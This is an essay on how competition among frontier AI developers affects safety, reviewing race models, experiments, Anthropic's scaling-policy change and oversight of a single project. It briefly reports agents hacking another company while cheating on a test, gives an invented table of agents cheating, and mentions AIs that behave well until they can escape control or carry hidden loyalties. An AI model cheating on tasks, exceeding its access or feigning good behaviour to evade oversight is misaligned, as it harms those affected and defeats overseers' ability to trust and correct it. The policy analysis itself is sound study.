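The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, which is a serious gap only if competition pushes companies to go faster than is safe. Researchers have used game theory to study whether it does. They describe a few imaginary developers, give each one something to gain and something to lose, and work out what each would do if all of them pursued their own interests. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

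Company leaders describe their position in much the same way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause at Davos, Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The models help show when such goodwill would be enough and when a binding rule or a merger would be needed.

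### A race the careless can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest and simplest models. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

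Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. A weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping precautions when µ is small, but usually can't when µ is large.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

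- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a victory is now more likely to end in disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, they choose total safety. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

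| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Merging five hostile teams into two would lower the risk from 80% to 50%. Halving their enmity but keeping them separate would lower it to 60%. Without a merger, all five would choose total safety only if enmity fell to 0.2, meaning that a loser still received 80% of the value of winning. The shared ownership Bostrom later proposed would lower enmity.

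More information usually makes the teams in this model less careful. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose total safety. If each knows its own capability, the risk is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which lets luck affect who wins a race between two states, finds that the race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads decide the race.

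Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% at µ = 6. At µ = 6, only weak teams cut safety, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two.

The model is a poor guide to how a monopoly would behave because it assumes that precautions have no downside for a team without rivals, so such a team chooses total safety.

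### Taking speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also identify a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to benefit from AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they can expect to lose from it. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan's two players deploy AGI at an expected loss for a similar reason, but in this model, whether firms do so depends on the number of competitors.

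Whether limiting compute makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but when there are few, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make it less dangerous. A compute cap could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms were left. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting the remaining firms.

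Two of their other remedies leave the firms separate. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious government project can have a similar effect on private competitors. Such a project might lower the risk even though it adds a developer to the race, so the risk depends on more than the number of developers.

### A commercial prize and a shared danger

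*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three American AI labs. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time to make the later stages less dangerous.

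In Gan's model, a lab benefits from finishing early because money is worth more now than later (the discount rate is 3% a year) and because a lead improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two equal rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%. But a catastrophe caused by any one lab destroys the value of all three labs.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. It would give up a month's return and some of its chance of winning, but it would remove only its own third of the danger. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least

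Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The contest's sensitivity to a head start, κ, is 7.5% a month, and π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. For three labs, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The delay would have to raise the chance of survival from 25% to roughly 27% for a lab to accept it.

A rule that set the same pace for every lab would change this calculation. Some lab would still win the prize, so the industry as a whole would lose only 0.25% for each month of delay. Waiting a month would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by more than that.

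| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the table would maximize the labs' combined value, so labs could favor it without caring about the public. But most of the benefit depends on a very long delay. A rule that added 51 months to the takeoff would reduce risk by 69 percentage points, while one limited to 12 months would reduce it by 28.

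Going from three labs to two would remove 22 points, and a fourth lab would add 6. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab added its own danger, labs might do less research as competitors joined, because each would have a smaller chance of winning the prize. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rose with each added lab.

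### What Gan assumed

The 18-month takeoff, the 50% research share and the 75% risk are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that strict safety requirements would lower the risk to 40%. Gan used that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Gan also set κ, rather than measuring it, so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't establish that companies race this hard, but it can show how strong the pull of the prize must be if they do, and how much they would slow down without it.

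Gan also tried a 25% risk for the race at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab accepts delay if it reduces the danger by at least 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the industry's threshold instead of 33 times. Companies still go much faster than they would if they acted together, but they have less to gain from an agreement.

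The lower figure also changes why labs race. At 75%, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan could remove the causes, and at 25% it accounts for 44%. The rest comes from each lab counting only part of the danger it creates. Below about 12%, labs would spend at least half their compute on research even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though Gan thinks a takeoff at full speed should be riskier than those general estimates. If one accepts the survey figures, only sharing out the prize would have little effect, and reducing the risk would require a limit on speed.

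### One careful lab, and the Accord

If only one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Gan also found that a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

This is less hopeful than the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose firms respond to a rival's commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model with N labs, when one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a lab's value without it. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. For two labs the threshold is zero, so the condition always holds. For three the prize must be more than three times as large as a lab's value without it, and for four more than eight times. A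 lab that slows down is therefore more likely to be followed when it has few rivals.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, since nothing in the Accord changes what a lab gains by being early. The audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise their research to the remaining 75% of compute, because safer AI makes waiting less valuable. With the same share of compute for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

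Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. On these figures the Accord could be well worth having, but it would be a poor substitute for a speed limit. Gan doesn't model the quality of audits, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of auditors finding a dangerous model in time.

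### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, labs choose one pace and keep to it. Real companies can watch each other and change course, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how that changes the outcome in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

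A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose both firms are at the threshold and the danger beyond it is a constant λ. If both raced instead of keeping to the safe pace, each firm's profits would grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is greater than that, both firms would be better off if they both held back. A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress lowers its profits whether or not it races too.

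With α = 2, β = 1 and safety improving at half the firms' top speed, those two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Danger beyond the threshold (λ) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and lasting restraint isn't |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either is stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Restraint is stable, and constant racing isn't |

In the middle range, the firms face something like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between the United States and China. Faster safety research would make restraint easier. If safety improved at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms would hold back even when the dangers were much smaller. Restraint also has to begin early enough. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

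Low danger here means low compared with the profits at stake. The firms count only their own losses, so a risk they find acceptable could still be intolerable to everyone else.

### Hidden models and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that first use new models internally. They represent this as a delay between building a model and revealing it. If safety improves at half speed, a firm that races secretly for six months will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, firms can sustain restraint if the delay is short but not if it is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, track their internal work.

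Armstrong and colleagues found that risk increased when teams learned how strong everyone was before making a single choice of precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead learn whether a rival is still holding back and can respond if it isn't. A regulator might therefore do better to let companies verify one another's compliance than to publish detailed rankings of who is ahead.

The difference also matters for the Accord. Its regular meetings and independent evaluators might help two firms expect restraint from each other, which Gan's model cannot represent. But competitors might learn very little from audits whose results can stay private.

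Better monitoring doesn't always make a race safer. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, two firms may each race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to notice in time if it stops. The same happens, however good the monitoring, if each thinks the other is too likely to be a firm that never stops. When the firms trust each other moderately, fast enough detection solves the problem, but smaller improvements can make it worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Tan similarly finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

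### Why publishing everything could slow the race

In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. This is surprising because people usually expect open research to speed a field up.

When findings are public, every lab works from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does. If one lab does a little more research, it moves the shared frontier a third as far as it would have moved its own. That brings the end of the takeoff closer by a third as much and adds a third as much danger. The lab therefore weighs speed against danger as the whole industry would. With separate frontiers, it would keep the whole gain in speed and add only a third of the danger.

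If the labs kept separate frontiers but had no prize to compete for, they would spend 0.33% of compute on research and the risk would be 12%. Open publication lowers research to 0.06% of compute, the same share as under the common rule.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, can also read what the labs publish.

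The Chinese companies that give away model weights fall far short of Gan's ideal of complete publication. Weights don't reveal all the methods behind a model or the experiments for the next one. Gan also leaves out misuse, which complete publication would make easier.

### One developer or one rule

With one lab, Gan's formula reduces to the discount rate, 0.25% a month, which is also the threshold under a common rule. A single lab has no prize to race for and takes into account all the danger it creates, so in this model a complete merger and a perfectly enforced rule produce the same pace and the same 6% risk.

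A common rule and a merger differ when enforcement is imperfect. Each lab under the rule could improve its chance of the prize by secretly going faster, while a merged lab would have no rivals to cheat. A merger is therefore more attractive if governments can't see how companies use their compute. But a single global project also depends on detecting secret training, and monitoring good enough to protect its monopoly would do much to enforce a common rule instead. The rule would still be somewhat harder to police, because inspectors would have to check how permitted data centres divide their compute as well as whether forbidden ones exist.

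With good monitoring, a merger may add very little caution. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each of two firms can immediately see when the other stops and knows the other is rational, they stop no earlier than a monopoly would. They also stop no later than a firm would if it always believed its rival was about to stop. In several versions of the model, these two limits are close together.

Profit can also make a monopoly less careful than competing firms. Fudenberg and Koh don't apply the profit formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to a lone firm, but doing so gives that firm the higher of the two cutoffs. Every improvement is worth more to it because no rival's progress offsets its gains. When λ is between 0.5 and 1 in the earlier example, the lone firm would race past the threshold, while two firms that trusted each other could hold back. An international project with public aims might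 be more careful, but because of those aims, not simply because it had no competitor.

The strongest support for having fewer developers comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and from most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even in these models, commitments, a cautious public project or lower enmity can provide part of the same safety benefit. Overall, the models support the claim that uncoordinated competition is dangerous much more clearly than the claim that there should be only one developer.

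### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a developer that uses its AI to seize power. A rough comparison shows how much that could matter. If governments can't enforce a common rule, the choice is between three racing labs and one monopoly. If a seizure of power would also be as bad as any other catastrophe, then at Gan's 75%, a merger would reduce the overall risk of catastrophe as long as it raised the risk of a seizure of power by less than 69 percentage points. At 25% the limit would be 21 points, and at the surveys' 5% to 10% it would be below 10.

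The model also leaves out bureaucracy, but that might matter less. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the risk at the common rule's slow pace would rise from 5.8% to 7.4%. An inefficient monopoly that went slowly would still be much safer than three efficient labs in a race. This comparison might not apply if the monopoly's managers hid problems or politicians demanded results by a certain date.

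The race models also leave out customers who care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one AI provider that sells its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. Tsoy found that competition generally makes these businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of a safer model.

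In Tsoy's model, the desire to beat a rival increases safety because customers notice faults and punish them. The model excludes catastrophic risks, which customers would struggle to judge. Competition could therefore plausibly make chatbots less rude and more reliable, but the model gives little reason to expect it to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. If a single project sold its AI to private companies, competition among them could make their products safer while the project itself still did too little about safety.

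The most important thing Gan's figures leave out is a rival outside the agreement. The common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, but Finke estimates that China is only about seven months behind the United States. If China kept going at full speed, American companies that followed the rule would lose their lead long before they finished. A seven-month delay would also reduce the risk less than the 12-month version, which still leaves it at 47%. Merging the American companies wouldn't remove the limit that China's progress puts on how long they can delay.

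## How people and companies behave under competition

Formal models assume that developers work out their best move and make it. Experiments with simple race games test whether people do that, and AI companies' conduct since 2023 gives some idea of how competition affects real developers.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose safe development, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a safe move earned 1. Against a rival who chose unsafe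 development, an unsafe move earned 2 points and a safe move earned 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A loser had no such risk and kept the points earned in each round.

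In a nine-round race, players who never changed their strategy would earn these amounts on average:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player earns more by playing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At the higher levels, a player limited to these two strategies earns more by doing the same as the rival, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

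Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for gambling would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even at 90%.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe. People who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later.

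The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when players' first moves were left out. For someone who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people copy a rival than that they take risks because they are behind. Even the copying result is only an association, which Fernández Domingos and Han found after their planned tests had failed.

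### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models from Google.

Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people's games included all of them. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

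Instructions could greatly change these habits. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for risk, measured before the game, made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't show whether more rivals make a race more reckless, because the payoffs changed with the number of companies. If everyone played safe, each of three companies earned about 0.33 points a round, while each of five lost 0.2.

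A model can also play plausibly without keeping track of the game. The one model that Pham and colleagues checked in detail, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence about how AI systems reason. But they suggest a risk in letting AI agents make safety decisions, because many copies of one model might all make the same mistake. A single project that relied on its own model throughout would be especially exposed to this risk.

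### From volunteers to firms

The volunteers had little to lose, and their choices couldn't hurt outsiders. A frontier company has far more at stake, along with lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, which might make it more careful. But it bears only part of the damage from a serious accident, which might make it less careful. The volunteers could also see every move their rival made, while companies can keep new models secret for months. The share of unsafe moves in the game is therefore a poor guide to how often companies will take risks. The volunteers' tendency to copy their rivals is more likely to apply to companies, since people also tend to copy their partners in other repeated games.

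A bigger limitation for comparing one project with many is that nobody played alone. Suppose a lone player earned 1 point for each safe round and 2 for each unsafe one, and was certain to win the prize. Nine safe rounds would earn 109 points, while nine unsafe rounds would earn about 106 on average, even at the lowest level of risk. So at that level, unsafe play earns more only because there is a rival. This is a calculation from the rules of the game, and another experiment would have to test whether people without rivals actually play safe.

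### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a race to the bottom, companies weaken their precautions because they fear falling behind. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

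The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, it would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, when a pause would put the company at the greatest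 disadvantage. With OpenAI only three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) said that tests for dangerous abilities had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody could yet achieve the highest standard of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably require government help. A single project would have no competitors, but its tests could be just as ambiguous.

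The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. However, the company also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The policy change is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken a company's promises about future models, but not that competition had already made Anthropic's models less safe.

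OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help that project. In principle, this could turn several projects into one without a government forcing them to merge. But OpenAI would have to judge that a rival met these conditions, and so far it has kept competing.

### A call to slow down together

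In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

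Amodei wanted companies to slow down together because a company that slowed down alone would risk its commercial advantage and America's lead in AI. Hassabis has made a similar argument, and Semafor reports that both men doubted any company could slow down without help from regulators.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
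2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that the company planned to give evaluators desks, access badges and laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Outside evaluators might find problems that delay a model, but hosting them doesn't require a company to slow down. The steps that would directly slow development depended on other companies and governments, and Amodei's second step might also need antitrust waivers.

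Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help it stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related criticism, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Amodei's proposal could be sincere and still benefit Anthropic, which is a reason to have someone else set the pace.

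ABC News reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team at Anthropic, announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors weren't acting responsibly. Benton wrote that he left to hold AI companies accountable. He said many safety researchers he knew felt that their companies were trapped in a race. They feared that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but that they risked taking part in enormous harm by continuing. People who resign in protest may not be typical, but Benton's account fits the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

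### How a race to the top is supposed to work

In a race to the top, companies improve their safety practices because customers, staff or governments reward them for it. Amodei's main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

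AI developers have sometimes copied a competitor's safety measures. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also copied its filters for blocking help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. These examples come from Anthropic's own account, which gives its policy considerable credit, but competitors did make their promises public.

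Imitation can also lower standards. After the February change, another company could reasonably ask why it should promise to pause if Anthropic wouldn't. Players in the race game likewise tended to make unsafe moves after a rival did, and to return to safe ones after a rival played safe. Laws such as California's are useful partly because they still bind a company when a competitor becomes less careful.

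Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy has a drawback, because staying in the lead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and because Amodei accepts that a company can encourage better practices without being first. OpenAI adopted a policy similar to Anthropic's in 2023, when OpenAI was widely seen as the leader, which supports that last point.

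Companies can also improve safety by testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in a 2025 pilot, and OpenAI published its findings. Felstead argues that such tests can reveal problems a developer misses in its own models. But either company could have refused to take part in the pilot.

### What public comparisons could show

Public comparisons could give companies another reason to improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that an independent tester gave the same tasks to AI agents from four companies and published how often they cheated:

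| Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| A | 1% |
| B | 4% |
| C | 8% |
| D | 50% |

If competition forced every developer down to the same low standard, the differences between companies should be much smaller. Results like these would be evidence against that idea, especially if companies A, B and C also had the most capable models. But they would also mean that neither customers nor governments had stopped company D from releasing a model that cheated in half of its runs.

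Cheating rates could vary widely between models for reasons other than how careful each company is. If company C had a second model that cheated in 60% of runs, the company's overall attitude to safety couldn't explain the gap between its two models. Differences in the models' training or capability might matter more.

Customers can notice when a coding agent fakes a result, so competition could plausibly reduce this kind of cheating, as in Tsoy's model. But an AI that behaved well until it had a chance to escape control could still get an excellent score on published tests, and companies might learn to pass those tests without making their AIs more honest elsewhere.

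### If there were only one developer

If company D in the example were the only developer, people might conclude that advanced AI agents simply cheat about half the time. They would have no result like company A's as evidence that a developer could do much better, so customers and governments would find it harder to tell whether the cause was a difficult technical problem or poor work.

A single project could create some comparisons itself by training several models in different ways, having separate teams test them and letting outside evaluators publish the results. But the teams would share an employer, which could choose what to test and what to release, and nobody could move to a competitor if the results were bad.

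A single project that was as careful as the best current developer would keep the worst models from the public. It also couldn't use a competitor's speed as an excuse for breaking a promise to pause. The record so far can't show whether a single project would keep that promise, because it covers only companies with rivals.

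## Is one project easier to oversee and secure, or a single point of failure?

A developer's promise to pause is worth little unless someone outside can tell when its leaders are breaking it. An overseer needs access to the developer's models, records and data centres, enough expertise to understand them, independence from the people it checks, and the power to stop their work. Merging all frontier development into one project would probably improve the overseer's access but weaken its independence. The effects on expertise and power are mixed.

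### What inspectors would gain and lose

A single project would be easier to inspect, because inspectors could deal with one management, read one set of records and run the same tests on every model. But ten companies aren't too many to inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has nearly 3,000 staff to oversee 54 nuclear power plants, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The number of buildings inspectors would have to visit depends more on how much compute exists than on who owns it.

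Some checks on AI chips would work equally well whether the chips had one owner or many. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so companies can keep their methods secret.

A single project might hire most of the people who understand frontier models, leaving few outside to question it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting overseers from independent groups such as METR, but cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Forethought points out that without experts at rival companies, it would also be easier to hide secret loyalties in a model.

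An international project would also make it harder to keep testers independent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now tests American companies' models. Under MacAskill's plan, Britain would be a founding member of the project, with equity and votes, so AISI would be testing a project its own government partly owned. Testers from countries outside the project would be more independent, but the project might refuse them access.

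A halt would be simpler to order with a single project, because one instruction would cover all permitted frontier training. But if a model already in use had a fault, withdrawing it could leave customers with no substitute. When export controls took Anthropic's best models offline for almost three weeks in June, customers could still use other companies' models. Officials might hesitate much longer before switching off a model that every hospital and bank depended on. A single project could reduce this problem by keeping older models ready as replacements, provided they didn't share the fault.

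### How many chances of disaster

Fewer developers would mean fewer chances for someone to build a catastrophic AGI. If five independent developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%. A single project would be safer if its own risk was below 9.6%, so it could be four times as dangerous as each of the five and still reduce the total risk.

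A merger would probably change the 2% as well. A project without rivals could spend more time on safety, but it might hide its mistakes or train just as many models. If it built five systems, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would again be 9.6%.

Developers copy one another's methods, so some of their failures would happen together. If half of each developer's risk came from a flaw they all share, such as a faulty training method, the chance that at least one fails would drop to 5.9%.

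Whether shared flaws make the world safer depends on whether other developers can contain a failure. They might have no way to stop a virus that one company's AI helped a terrorist design. They could more plausibly help to contain an AI that was attacking computer networks, if their own systems were sound and could find and repair the weaknesses it was using. The same five developers can therefore look dangerous or very safe:

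| Share of each developer's risk that comes from a common flaw | Catastrophe if any one fails | Catastrophe only if all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half | 5.9% | 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

A single project with a 2% chance of failure has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five equally careful developers can't do better if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If sound developers can contain a bad one, five are much safer than one when their flaws differ, but having five only halves the risk when half of it comes from flaws they share.

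In practice, developers could contain some failures but not others. If failures were independent and nobody could contain a failure of the single project, five developers would be safer than one only if they could contain more than about 80% of one another's failures. They would probably fall short of that if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

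How much protection several developers offer depends on how different their mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The models' average was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

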